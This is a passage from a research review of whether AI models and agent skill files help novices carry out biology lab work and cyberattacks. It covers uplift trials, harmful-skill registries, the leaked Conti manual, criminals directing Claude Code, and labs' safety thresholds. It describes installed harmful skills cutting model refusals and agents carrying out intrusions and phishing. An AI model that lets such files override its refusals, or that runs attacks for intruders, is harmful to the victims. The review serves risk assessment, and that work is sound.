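even though about 198 of the 200 would be expected to fail. Breivik is therefore a poor guide to what a typical beginner can do, but a reasonable warning against relying on typical beginners.

A short record of failures is weak evidence too. If ten independent groups had tried to make a biological weapon and all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence. Only one of the five programs Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied belonged to a group outside government. Her evidence about how large organizations lose and rebuild know-how is far better than anyone's evidence about small groups.

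No program in this history had an adviser that could answer questions at any hour. At Stepnogorsk, visiting designers succeeded where the written protocols had failed. A playbook is like the protocols, and a model that discusses it with the reader is a little more like the designers. But a model that receives only typed questions can't watch someone work and correct a mistake the person didn't know to mention, as a visitor can. Whether AI weakens the barrier depends on how much of the designers' help came from talking and how much from watching. Researchers can test the effect more directly by giving beginners a model and seeing what they manage to do in a laboratory.

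## Does written AI guidance let novices do laboratory work?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks on their own. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models.

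### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All of them took a four-hour course in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For the internet group, the study's computers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could message anyone for help.

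The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette, keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a low-risk research virus that cannot multiply by itself, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three were the core tasks, which together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

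Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, pick the materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who graded their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

These are the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, with the more precise figures for the core tasks from the full paper:

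| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### The main result

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks, so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to AI more than doubling them.

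The trial was too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the rates they saw, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial does show that success was rare even with AI. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so a true rate above about 13% is unlikely.

Most forecasters overestimated the beginners. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were available: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists, who do this kind of work for a living, overestimated the most, with medians of 30% and 40%,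 though 17 people is a small sample.

The few complete successes also seem to have come from unusually able people. In the internet group, about 14 participants completed the cloning and about nine produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, one or two people would have managed both, but at least five did. The average for novices is therefore a poor guide to what the most capable can do.

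### Signs of a smaller benefit

Cell culture is the task where AI most likely helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large in the AI group's favor about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), which just misses the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a gap that met the threshold (P = 0.025). Excluding dropouts can distort a comparison, though 64 people remained in each group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts.

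Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, a modest benefit is likely, though there may be none, and a threefold benefit is very unlikely.

They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. But they do suggest that the models helped people start the tasks and get further in them, even when people didn't finish.

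### How hard are the basic skills?

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult because a mentor normally teaches people sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by eye. But more than half of the internet group learned enough to pass without a mentor or an AI model.

People who study biological risk disagree about how much tacit knowledge holds novices back. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes biology as an apprenticeship in which people improve by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. Even pipetting takes a feel for the material, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this treats very different skills as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to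 run a protocol and recognize common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

The trial partly supports both. About four-fifths of the novices passed the pipetting test without a teacher, although so many failed at first that the organizers added an easier standard on the second day to let people move on. Novices succeeded much less often at the longer tasks, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A trial with harmless materials cannot test Jia and colleagues' further claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, because that claim is about weapons rather than learning.

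### Demonstration and text

Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and visually assessing cells "may be more effectively conveyed through demonstration" than through text. That would fit what happened at the Soviet anthrax plant, where visiting designers succeeded after written protocols had failed.

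The trial didn't test this guess, though it is a reasonable one. Both groups had YouTube, so the trial didn't compare people who had videos with people who didn't. The AI group also divided its questions among several models, so rating each model separately may understate how much they helped together.

The results for individual tasks don't fit the explanation very well either. The AI group had its largest advantage in cell culture, which depends heavily on the skills that Hong and colleagues think are better shown than described. That group did worse than the internet group only in cloning, which begins with a puzzle that a person can solve entirely on a computer.

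Some participants may not have used the models well. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

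### When the advice was wrong

Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the cloning task, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded at the task. At first, this suggested that the other 44 knew what to use but lacked the manual skill to do the lab work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% in the original count.

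The models had often given incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that these mistakes, along with a lack of hands-on skill, may explain part of the disappointing result. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That would be 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at lab work. Practical skill (or luck) mattered too, since 17 people with a workable plan still failed.

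When an experiment fails, a beginner can't easily tell whether the plan was wrong or badly executed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raised this as one objection to relying on AI-written protocols, and here it seems to have been right. However, the objection depends on how often the models are wrong, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that older models made. The older models also coped much less well with poorly written questions, the kind novices tend to ask.

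### Other trials at the bench

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task, which takes about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five people had access to OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had access to the internet alone.

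On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five who used the internet without AI. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favor of AI about one time in four. The paper reports totals of four and three after a second attempt, but its own account of that attempt brings the internet group's total to only two. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, so the study cannot show what they would have managed alone.

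The study's observations of how people used the models are more useful than its totals. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, the model often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. People also found the video and sound distracting and mostly used text instead. The o1 model made fewer such mistakes, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

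According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. AISI also reported that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. The first finding is about writing a plan, not doing lab work, and the second doesn't show how many novices would have succeeded without a model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, quite a few did.

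### Much larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of novices on eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

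Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times higher with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

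The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. In a test like this, a person can only pass on the model's answer or make it worse. In laboratory work, someone still has to carry the answer out, so a model's own score is much less informative about the result.

The participants were also poor judges of what had helped them. They most often named explanations and finding information as the most useful help, and only 12% named detecting errors. But an analysis of their written answers found that AI greatly increased the correction of major errors and did not significantly change how much people explained or researched for themselves. This is another reason to be cautious about the ratings for YouTube.

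AI didn't improve scores on one of the eight sets, a long virology task for which every participant received the published paper describing the method. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that because participants already had the paper, they didn't need the most useful help a model could give, which was finding the right source. The result is harder to interpret because the organizers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. Nobody attempted the task without the paper, so its effect wasn't measured. Still, this task came closer than anything else in these trials to testing what a good written procedure does for a beginner.

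### Planning exercises and trained biologists

In several other trials, people wrote plans and experts graded them. In 2024, researchers at RAND compared teams planning a biological attack on paper with and without one of two AI models, and found no significant difference in the grades. The models were public versions that often refused to help. Also in 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave some of them a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. Compared with the internet alone, AI raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. When the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked trained biologists in 2025 to assess an unfamiliar hazard, those with AI did slightly worse, partly because false statements in the models' answers misled them.

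Later trials with stronger models found larger gains. Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, biologists using Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those without it, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

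These results suggest that trained people may gain at least as much from AI as novices do, since they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. But the results all come from work on paper, and nobody seems to have published a trial of how much AI helps trained biologists at the bench. Such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices. A METR post (2026) by a researcher who worked on the Cambridge trial points out that experts are harder to recruit, and that success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

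### Old models and no playbook

The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies released four frontier models while it was running. Participants did not get access to GPT-5 until day 28 or Claude Opus 4.1 until day 35. All the models in the trial are now well behind the best available ones.

Findings about language models tend to go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had become much weaker. Those that disappeared were mostly failures of capability, such as inventing references. Wrong advice about which pieces of DNA to combine is also a failure of capability, so newer models may make that mistake less often, but they won't directly fix a beginner's unsteady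 hands.

After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the trouble with cloning had begun in the work done on a computer, so the figures may be too low. Repeating the trial with current models would be far more informative than further analysis of the 2025 data.

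None of these trials gave novices a playbook distilled from successful runs. In the Cambridge trial, participants could ask a model for a procedure, but the model had to write it from general knowledge, with no record of anyone succeeding in that laboratory with those materials. Agents gained nothing on average from skills written that way in SkillsBench, whereas skills distilled from successful runs often helped them. The same might be true of people. A procedure written by someone who had completed the cloning would have spared 31 participants a plan that couldn't work. It might have helped the 17 who had a workable plan and still failed much less.

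## Are harmful playbooks already in circulation?

Thousands of public skills describe how to do things that AI companies forbid, and some intruders have given agents written procedures of their own. It is much harder to tell whether those procedures let anyone do something they couldn't have done before.

Most research on dangerous skills is about *malicious* skills, which attack the person who installs them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skill that looks like a calculator but secretly gives a stranger control of the user's computer. A *harmful* skill, by contrast, does what its description promises, but the promised use breaks AI companies' usage policies. The user is the wrongdoer, and the victim is someone else, such as a person whose private data the agent collects.

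By August 2026, researchers had studied malicious skills enough for *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) to draw on 13 public sources. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills, ran the suspicious ones in isolated environments with fake passwords as bait, and confirmed that 157 were malicious. One attacker was behind more than half of them, and the registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. These skills endanger users, but their number is a poor measure of how far dangerous know-how has spread, because attackers write them to steal from users rather than to teach them.

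### What two registries held in March 2026

In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the first large count of harmful skills. They collected 98,440 skills from two registries, ClawHub and Skills.Rest. The total is close to Liu and colleagues' by coincidence. They drew up 21 categories of harm from the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model then read each skill's name, description and section headings, and scored how likely the skill was to fall into each category.

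| | ClawHub | Skills.Rest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills collected | 26,629 | 71,811 | 98,440 |
| Judged harmful | 2,355 (8.84%) | 2,503 (3.49%) | 4,858 (4.93%) |
| For a prohibited use | 1,607 (6.0%) | 1,568 (2.2%) | 3,175 (3.2%) |
| Only for advice without safeguards | 748 (2.8%) | 935 (1.3%) | 1,683 (1.7%) |

The last row covers skills that give advice in fields such as medicine, law or finance without asking for human review or disclosing that an AI is involved. One such skill uses published clinical methods to estimate how likely intensive-care patients are to die. Letting an agent do this alone may be unwise, but it has little to do with crime. For questions about dangerous know-how, 3.2% is therefore a better figure than 4.93%. Even that is probably too high, since about a quarter of the skills the model flagged in a hand-checked sample were not harmful.

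The model assigned 1,134 skills to cyberattacks, 962 to privacy violations, 926 to fraud and scams, and 732 to abuse of online platforms. Only 24 were about weapons and 10 about attacks on critical infrastructure. Some skills belong to more than one category.

There may be even fewer real weapons skills than that. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues built a test set with ten skills per category, they took only one weapons skill from the registries and wrote the other nine themselves. For election interference, they used none of the 46 skills the model had flagged. Presumably few of the flagged skills in these categories were clear examples.

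This distribution is roughly what one would expect from the earlier experiments with playbooks. An agent can carry out fraud and intrusion entirely on a computer, and it often finds out quickly whether it succeeded. Building a weapon also requires materials and manual skill. But people who write weapons skills may avoid public registries, and a count of public files would miss their work.

The share of skills that were harmful was about two and a half times as high on ClawHub as on Skills.Rest, although both registries say they screen skills. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a registry's design matters more than its moderation. Two registries are too few to establish this, especially since they differ in many ways. Authors publish directly on ClawHub, while Skills.Rest mostly links to files on the code-sharing site GitHub. The two also held almost the same number of harmful skills,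 so ClawHub's share may be higher only because it had fewer harmless ones.

Skills.Rest and ClawHub also had different kinds of harmful skills. Skills.Rest had 851 of the 1,134 cyberattack skills, while ClawHub had more skills for fraud, privacy violations and platform abuse. ClawHub screens skills for threats to the person installing them, such as known malware, so a skill that openly explains how to run a scam may pass.

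These figures are already old. ClawHub has more than tripled in size since March, and the registries removed some of the harmful skills after Jiang, Zhang and colleagues reported them. Nobody seems to have repeated the count.

### A harmful label does not show that a skill works

The researchers judged each skill by its purpose and didn't run any of the flagged ones to see whether they worked. The model that flagged them had read only a description and some headings from each. A skill for committing fraud can be as vague as many of the self-written skills in SkillsBench, and since the average public skill is mediocre, many harmful ones are probably not much use either.

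Downloads are a little more informative. The median harmful skill on ClawHub had 261 downloads, compared with 229 for other skills, and 2.2% of harmful skills had no downloads, compared with 12.6% of the others. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of demand, but some downloads may come from curiosity or automated collection. Users also leave little feedback on whether a skill helped them. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of the skills on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment.

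Whether a cyberattack skill is harmful often depends on who uses it. Companies hire security testers to break into their systems and report the weak points, and these testers use many of the same methods as criminals. Some of the 1,134 cyberattack skills probably have mostly lawful users. Skills that run scams are much less likely to.

### Refusals with a harmful skill installed

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a harmful skill changes how readily a model helps. They used 200 skills, of which 138 came from the registries and 62 were their own. Six models responded to a harmful task for each skill. One of the six, GPT-5.4-Mini, also rated the harmfulness of every response, including its own, from 1 to 5. A refusal scored zero. For prohibited uses, any other response received

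*harm score = (rating − 1) / 4*

so that 1 is the worst possible score. For the advice categories, the score was lower if the response recommended human review or disclosed the use of AI.

Without the skill, the models refused 59.6% of the time and had an average harm score of 0.27. With the skill installed, they refused 42.4% of the time and the score rose to 0.47. In a third condition, they refused 9.8% of the time and the score rose to 0.76.

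These averages combine advice tasks with prohibited uses. The models almost never refused the advice tasks, with or without a skill, and those tasks account for about four-fifths of the original 0.27. For prohibited uses alone, the score was 0.08 without the skill and 0.34 with it. The overall increase ranged from 0.05 to 0.41 across models. All six models are now well behind the best available ones, so the exact figures matter less than the rise in every model's score.

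The models only wrote plans, which nobody carried out. A response that repeats a detailed skill will also tend to get a higher rating, although the user already had the skill and may have learned nothing new. That can't explain the whole increase, because the models also refused less often. The experiment is good evidence that a skill can weaken a model's refusals, but it doesn't show how much more harm a user could do.

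### The Conti manual

Criminals were writing playbooks for one another before AI agents could read them. Conti, a ransomware group, locked organizations' files and demanded money to release them. It relied on affiliates to break into the victims' networks. On 5 August 2021, a former affiliate posted the group's training documents on a Russian-language forum. Conti normally used them to bring in new affiliates, according to Flashpoint's *Disgruntled Conti Affiliate Leaks Ransomware Training Documents*. The Record's *Disgruntled ransomware affiliate leaks the Conti gang's technical manuals* (2021) reported that the leaker seemed unhappy about the pay.

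The leak contained more than 100 megabytes of tools and documents, according to Dark Reading's *Translated ransomware playbook gives insight into gang operations*. Cisco Talos, the security research group that translated the documents, found the instructions "meticulous and easy to follow". Its analysts thought someone very new to this kind of crime could use them to break into a large company's network. They concluded that Conti's affiliates had all levels of skill, and that the people carrying out an advanced attack "may not necessarily be advanced" themselves. The leaker, apparently a young, low-ranking member, claimed to be interested in IT but not to be a professional tester.

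Much of the manual came from open sources, and its writers borrowed heavily from another Russian-language guide. Their contribution was mostly to select and order the material, so that an affiliate didn't have to work out which of many public methods to use, or when. Skills seemed to help agents for a similar reason in the experiments by Jiang, Huang and colleagues.

Talos based its judgment about beginners on reading the manual, not on watching beginners use it. The affiliates also had other help. The leak included a working copy of the main attack program, and the documents refer to team leads and group chats, where a confused newcomer could presumably ask questions. Someone who downloaded the files from the forum got the text and some of the tools, but not the colleagues. Access to colleagues was decisive at Stepnogorsk, the Soviet anthrax plant, although the staff there were trying to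 make a physical product.

The manual also didn't fully match what real intruders did. Many of its methods appeared in cases Talos had investigated, but affiliates following the manual would do one step by hand that intruders usually automated. The leaker later claimed to have held back the group's more private material. Once the manual was public, defenders could study it too.

The leak shows that a successful criminal group thought its methods were worth writing down for less experienced members. Talos gives no figures on how many affiliates succeeded because of the manual or how many outsiders used it after the leak.

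### Procedures that intruders gave to agents

By 2025, criminals could give their instructions to an agent instead of a recruit. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organizations in about a month. These organizations included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal had put their preferred methods into a file of standing instructions that Claude Code used in every session.

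The file was effectively a playbook, but it may not have mattered much. Anthropic calls it "simply a preferential guide" and reports that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. The file recorded how the criminal liked to work, and much of the remaining know-how came from the model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, has clearer examples of intruders using skills. One actor, whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used skills to run the automated parts of its phishing campaigns, which tricked people into giving up access to their accounts. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the skills.

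The people in this case were probably experienced spies who already knew how to do this work. Skills let them do more of it with less labor, which is a serious problem for the victims. But the case doesn't show that a skill can make up for missing expertise.

Another intruder, a Russian-speaking criminal, broke into one AI company's test system and then tried the same approach on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, adapting it slightly for each. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the method existed as a written playbook, as software, or only in the criminal's head.

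The best example of codification comes from propaganda, where some operations reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions and kept shared files of approved sources. Anthropic notes that the people producing the content therefore didn't need to coordinate, or even know of one another. One person was preparing a course to teach the method to others. The files made propaganda easier to produce, but most of the content that Anthropic found across its nine influence cases attracted little or no genuine engagement.

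Written procedures may matter more as agents take over the technical work. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, or how they organize the work of AI systems, rather than in technical skill. Orchestration fits well into a playbook, but it can also be built into software. Several of the 2026 intruders used public programs for running automated attacks. Anyone who downloads such a program gets much of the organization ready-made and may not need a written guide.

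Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that an inexperienced hacker had breached 14 companies while the agents did the legwork. If his prompts really were that vague, most of the know-how must have come from the models. But he left "gaping holes" in his own work, so the agents hadn't given him an expert's judgment.

Anthropic's cases are not a fair sample. The company chose them because they were notable, and it can observe only what people do with its own models. It also has no comparison group. Its claim that an operation would once have required a team is its investigators' estimate of what the same people could have done without AI. The estimate may well be right, but it covers the effect of the whole system, including the model, the harness and any written instructions, so it can't show how much the instructions contributed.

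### Has an agent written any of these playbooks?

People seem to have supplied most of the procedures in these cases. Conti's members wrote their manual without agents, and the extortionist in 2025 gave Claude Code a file of personal preferences. Anthropic's 2026 report has an appendix of skills "developed by threat actors", which could cover skills people wrote themselves as well as skills they had Claude write.

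The nearest thing to an agent-written playbook comes from a Chinese-speaking espionage group in the same report. The group had agents search security products for unknown weaknesses around the clock. These agents consulted a knowledge base, which Anthropic says they had built up over time. The group also saved standing instructions and the state of its work between sessions. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new weaknesses in a month.

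This shows that intruders' agents keep records and reuse them. But a knowledge base can list facts about products without containing any procedures. Anthropic also doesn't say that anyone outside the group received this one. It's unclear how well the agents would have done without it, and the group had some expertise of its own, since at least one member had worked at a security company.

The question can't be answered from the registries either, because Jiang, Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many of the harmful skills were written by AI. In the separate collection that Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied, at least 14.4% of skills carried a mark of AI authorship. If the same share held for the 4,858 harmful skills, about 700 would be AI-written. Many of those would probably be written from a model's general knowledge, and skills of that kind gave agents no benefit on average in SkillsBench.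 Skills distilled from successful runs are the ones to worry about, but a registry listing rarely shows which kind a skill is.

No public case shows that an agent-written playbook made an attack possible. To show this, investigators would need evidence that an agent wrote the playbook from its own runs, such as the file's history. They would also need to find a different person or agent using it in an attack, and have reason to think that this attacker would have failed without it. The last condition is the hardest to meet because a current model may be able to do the same work without the playbook. Researchers could test this in a closed environment by having the same agent attempt the task with and without it.

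Collections of incidents can help with at most the first two conditions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 public disclosures about AI agents and separates demonstrated weaknesses from events that caused real harm. It contains only what people chose to disclose, so it can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen or determine what caused them.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. Attackers have strong reasons to keep a good playbook private, and an AI company can see one only if it passes through the company's systems. Conti's manual became public because a member of the group was angry about money and leaked it. An agent that writes a playbook for its operator has no such grievance, and a single operator working with agents has fewer colleagues who might leak it.

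## Do safety evaluations count on expertise staying scarce?

Before a major release, AI companies test what a model can do, or what people can do with its help, and compare the results with thresholds they set in advance. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Several thresholds depend on whether the model can make up for a skill that a person lacks. If a playbook can also make up for part of that skill, testing the model alone may give the wrong answer.

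### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports tests of that model, a model reaches CB-1 if it "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, by "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which Anthropic calls "the limiting factor" in developing them. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic gave "undergraduate STEM degrees" as an example of a basic technical background.

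The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has levels named High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry, which covers a model that gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background".

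Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also applies to Google DeepMind's models, defines its main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in terms of "low to medium resourced actors". It doesn't mention novices, and the phrase could describe a small group of trained biologists as well as an amateur. A second, lower level covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

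| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "someone with a basic technical background" | Not part of the short definition | A known weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | People who lack "rare expert talent" | Not part of the short definition | A novel weapon |
| OpenAI, High | "novice" actors | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | A known biological or chemical threat |
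| Google, uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | A world without generative AI | Additional harm "at severe scale" |

The cyber thresholds don't refer to novices. OpenAI's High level describes a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google asks whether a model helps with "high impact cyber attacks" enough to add severe expected harm. OpenAI presumably counts skilled people among the bottlenecks, but most cyber tests measure what an agent achieves by itself, so they depend less on what a human user knows. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

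### Who takes part, and what the others may use

Any test of whether a model helps novices depends on who the novices are. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had "only basic internet resources", and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The participants came from two contracting firms, and Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other companies, although OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with biologists and students in 2024.

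If such a group fails even with the model's help, the company can infer that most people like them would fail too. That inference holds only while the skills they lacked remain hard to get. A playbook that supplied one of those skills could change the result without any change to the model.

Using people with internet access as the comparison group can also make a model look less dangerous when more people can do a task with it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of novices can complete a task using the internet and 15% can with a model as well, an uplift of 10 percentage points. An agent then writes a good playbook for the task, and someone publishes it. A year later, 12% succeed with the internet and 18% with the internet and the same model. The measured uplift has fallen to six points, although more novices can now complete the task with the model.

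A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Measured against the original 5%, the uplift in the second year is 13 points. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 and Google's comparison with a world without generative AI both use fixed baselines in principle. Such baselines are hard to recreate in a trial. Organizers can block AI tools, as they did in the Cambridge laboratory trial, but it would be much harder to block every web page written with an AI model's help.

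A fixed baseline also doesn't show which model is responsible for the extra three points. One model wrote the playbook, and another may have helped the novice follow it, but the thresholds apply to one model at a time.

### Judgments that experts are still needed

For its strongest models, Anthropic no longer counts on a novice's lack of skill. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, so safeguards have to provide the protection that scarce expertise was supposed to provide. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's top models, Fable and Mythos, are the same model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

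Anthropic openly counts on expertise being scarce in its CB-2 judgment. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2 and that "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise". According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the earlier card, the problem was mistakes that are hard to catch. A team would still need a specialist to catch them.

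Anthropic (2026) also revised the definition of CB-2 on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern", and called the change a clarification. The old wording covered helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. A model now meets the definition only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

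Even so, the new wording could affect which models meet the threshold. A model that makes an expert team much faster but can't replace its experts falls below the new threshold, though the old wording might have covered it. In June, Anthropic concluded in its *Claude Fable 5* card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

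Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams used the model to work on one of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. The best-rated report came from a team of phage experts, and no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

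The model saved people a lot of time. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports that teams produced with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the teams worked more than seven times as fast by the graders' estimate. However, these figures are estimates, not comparisons with unaided teams, and the novices in the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues were poor judges of how AI had helped them.

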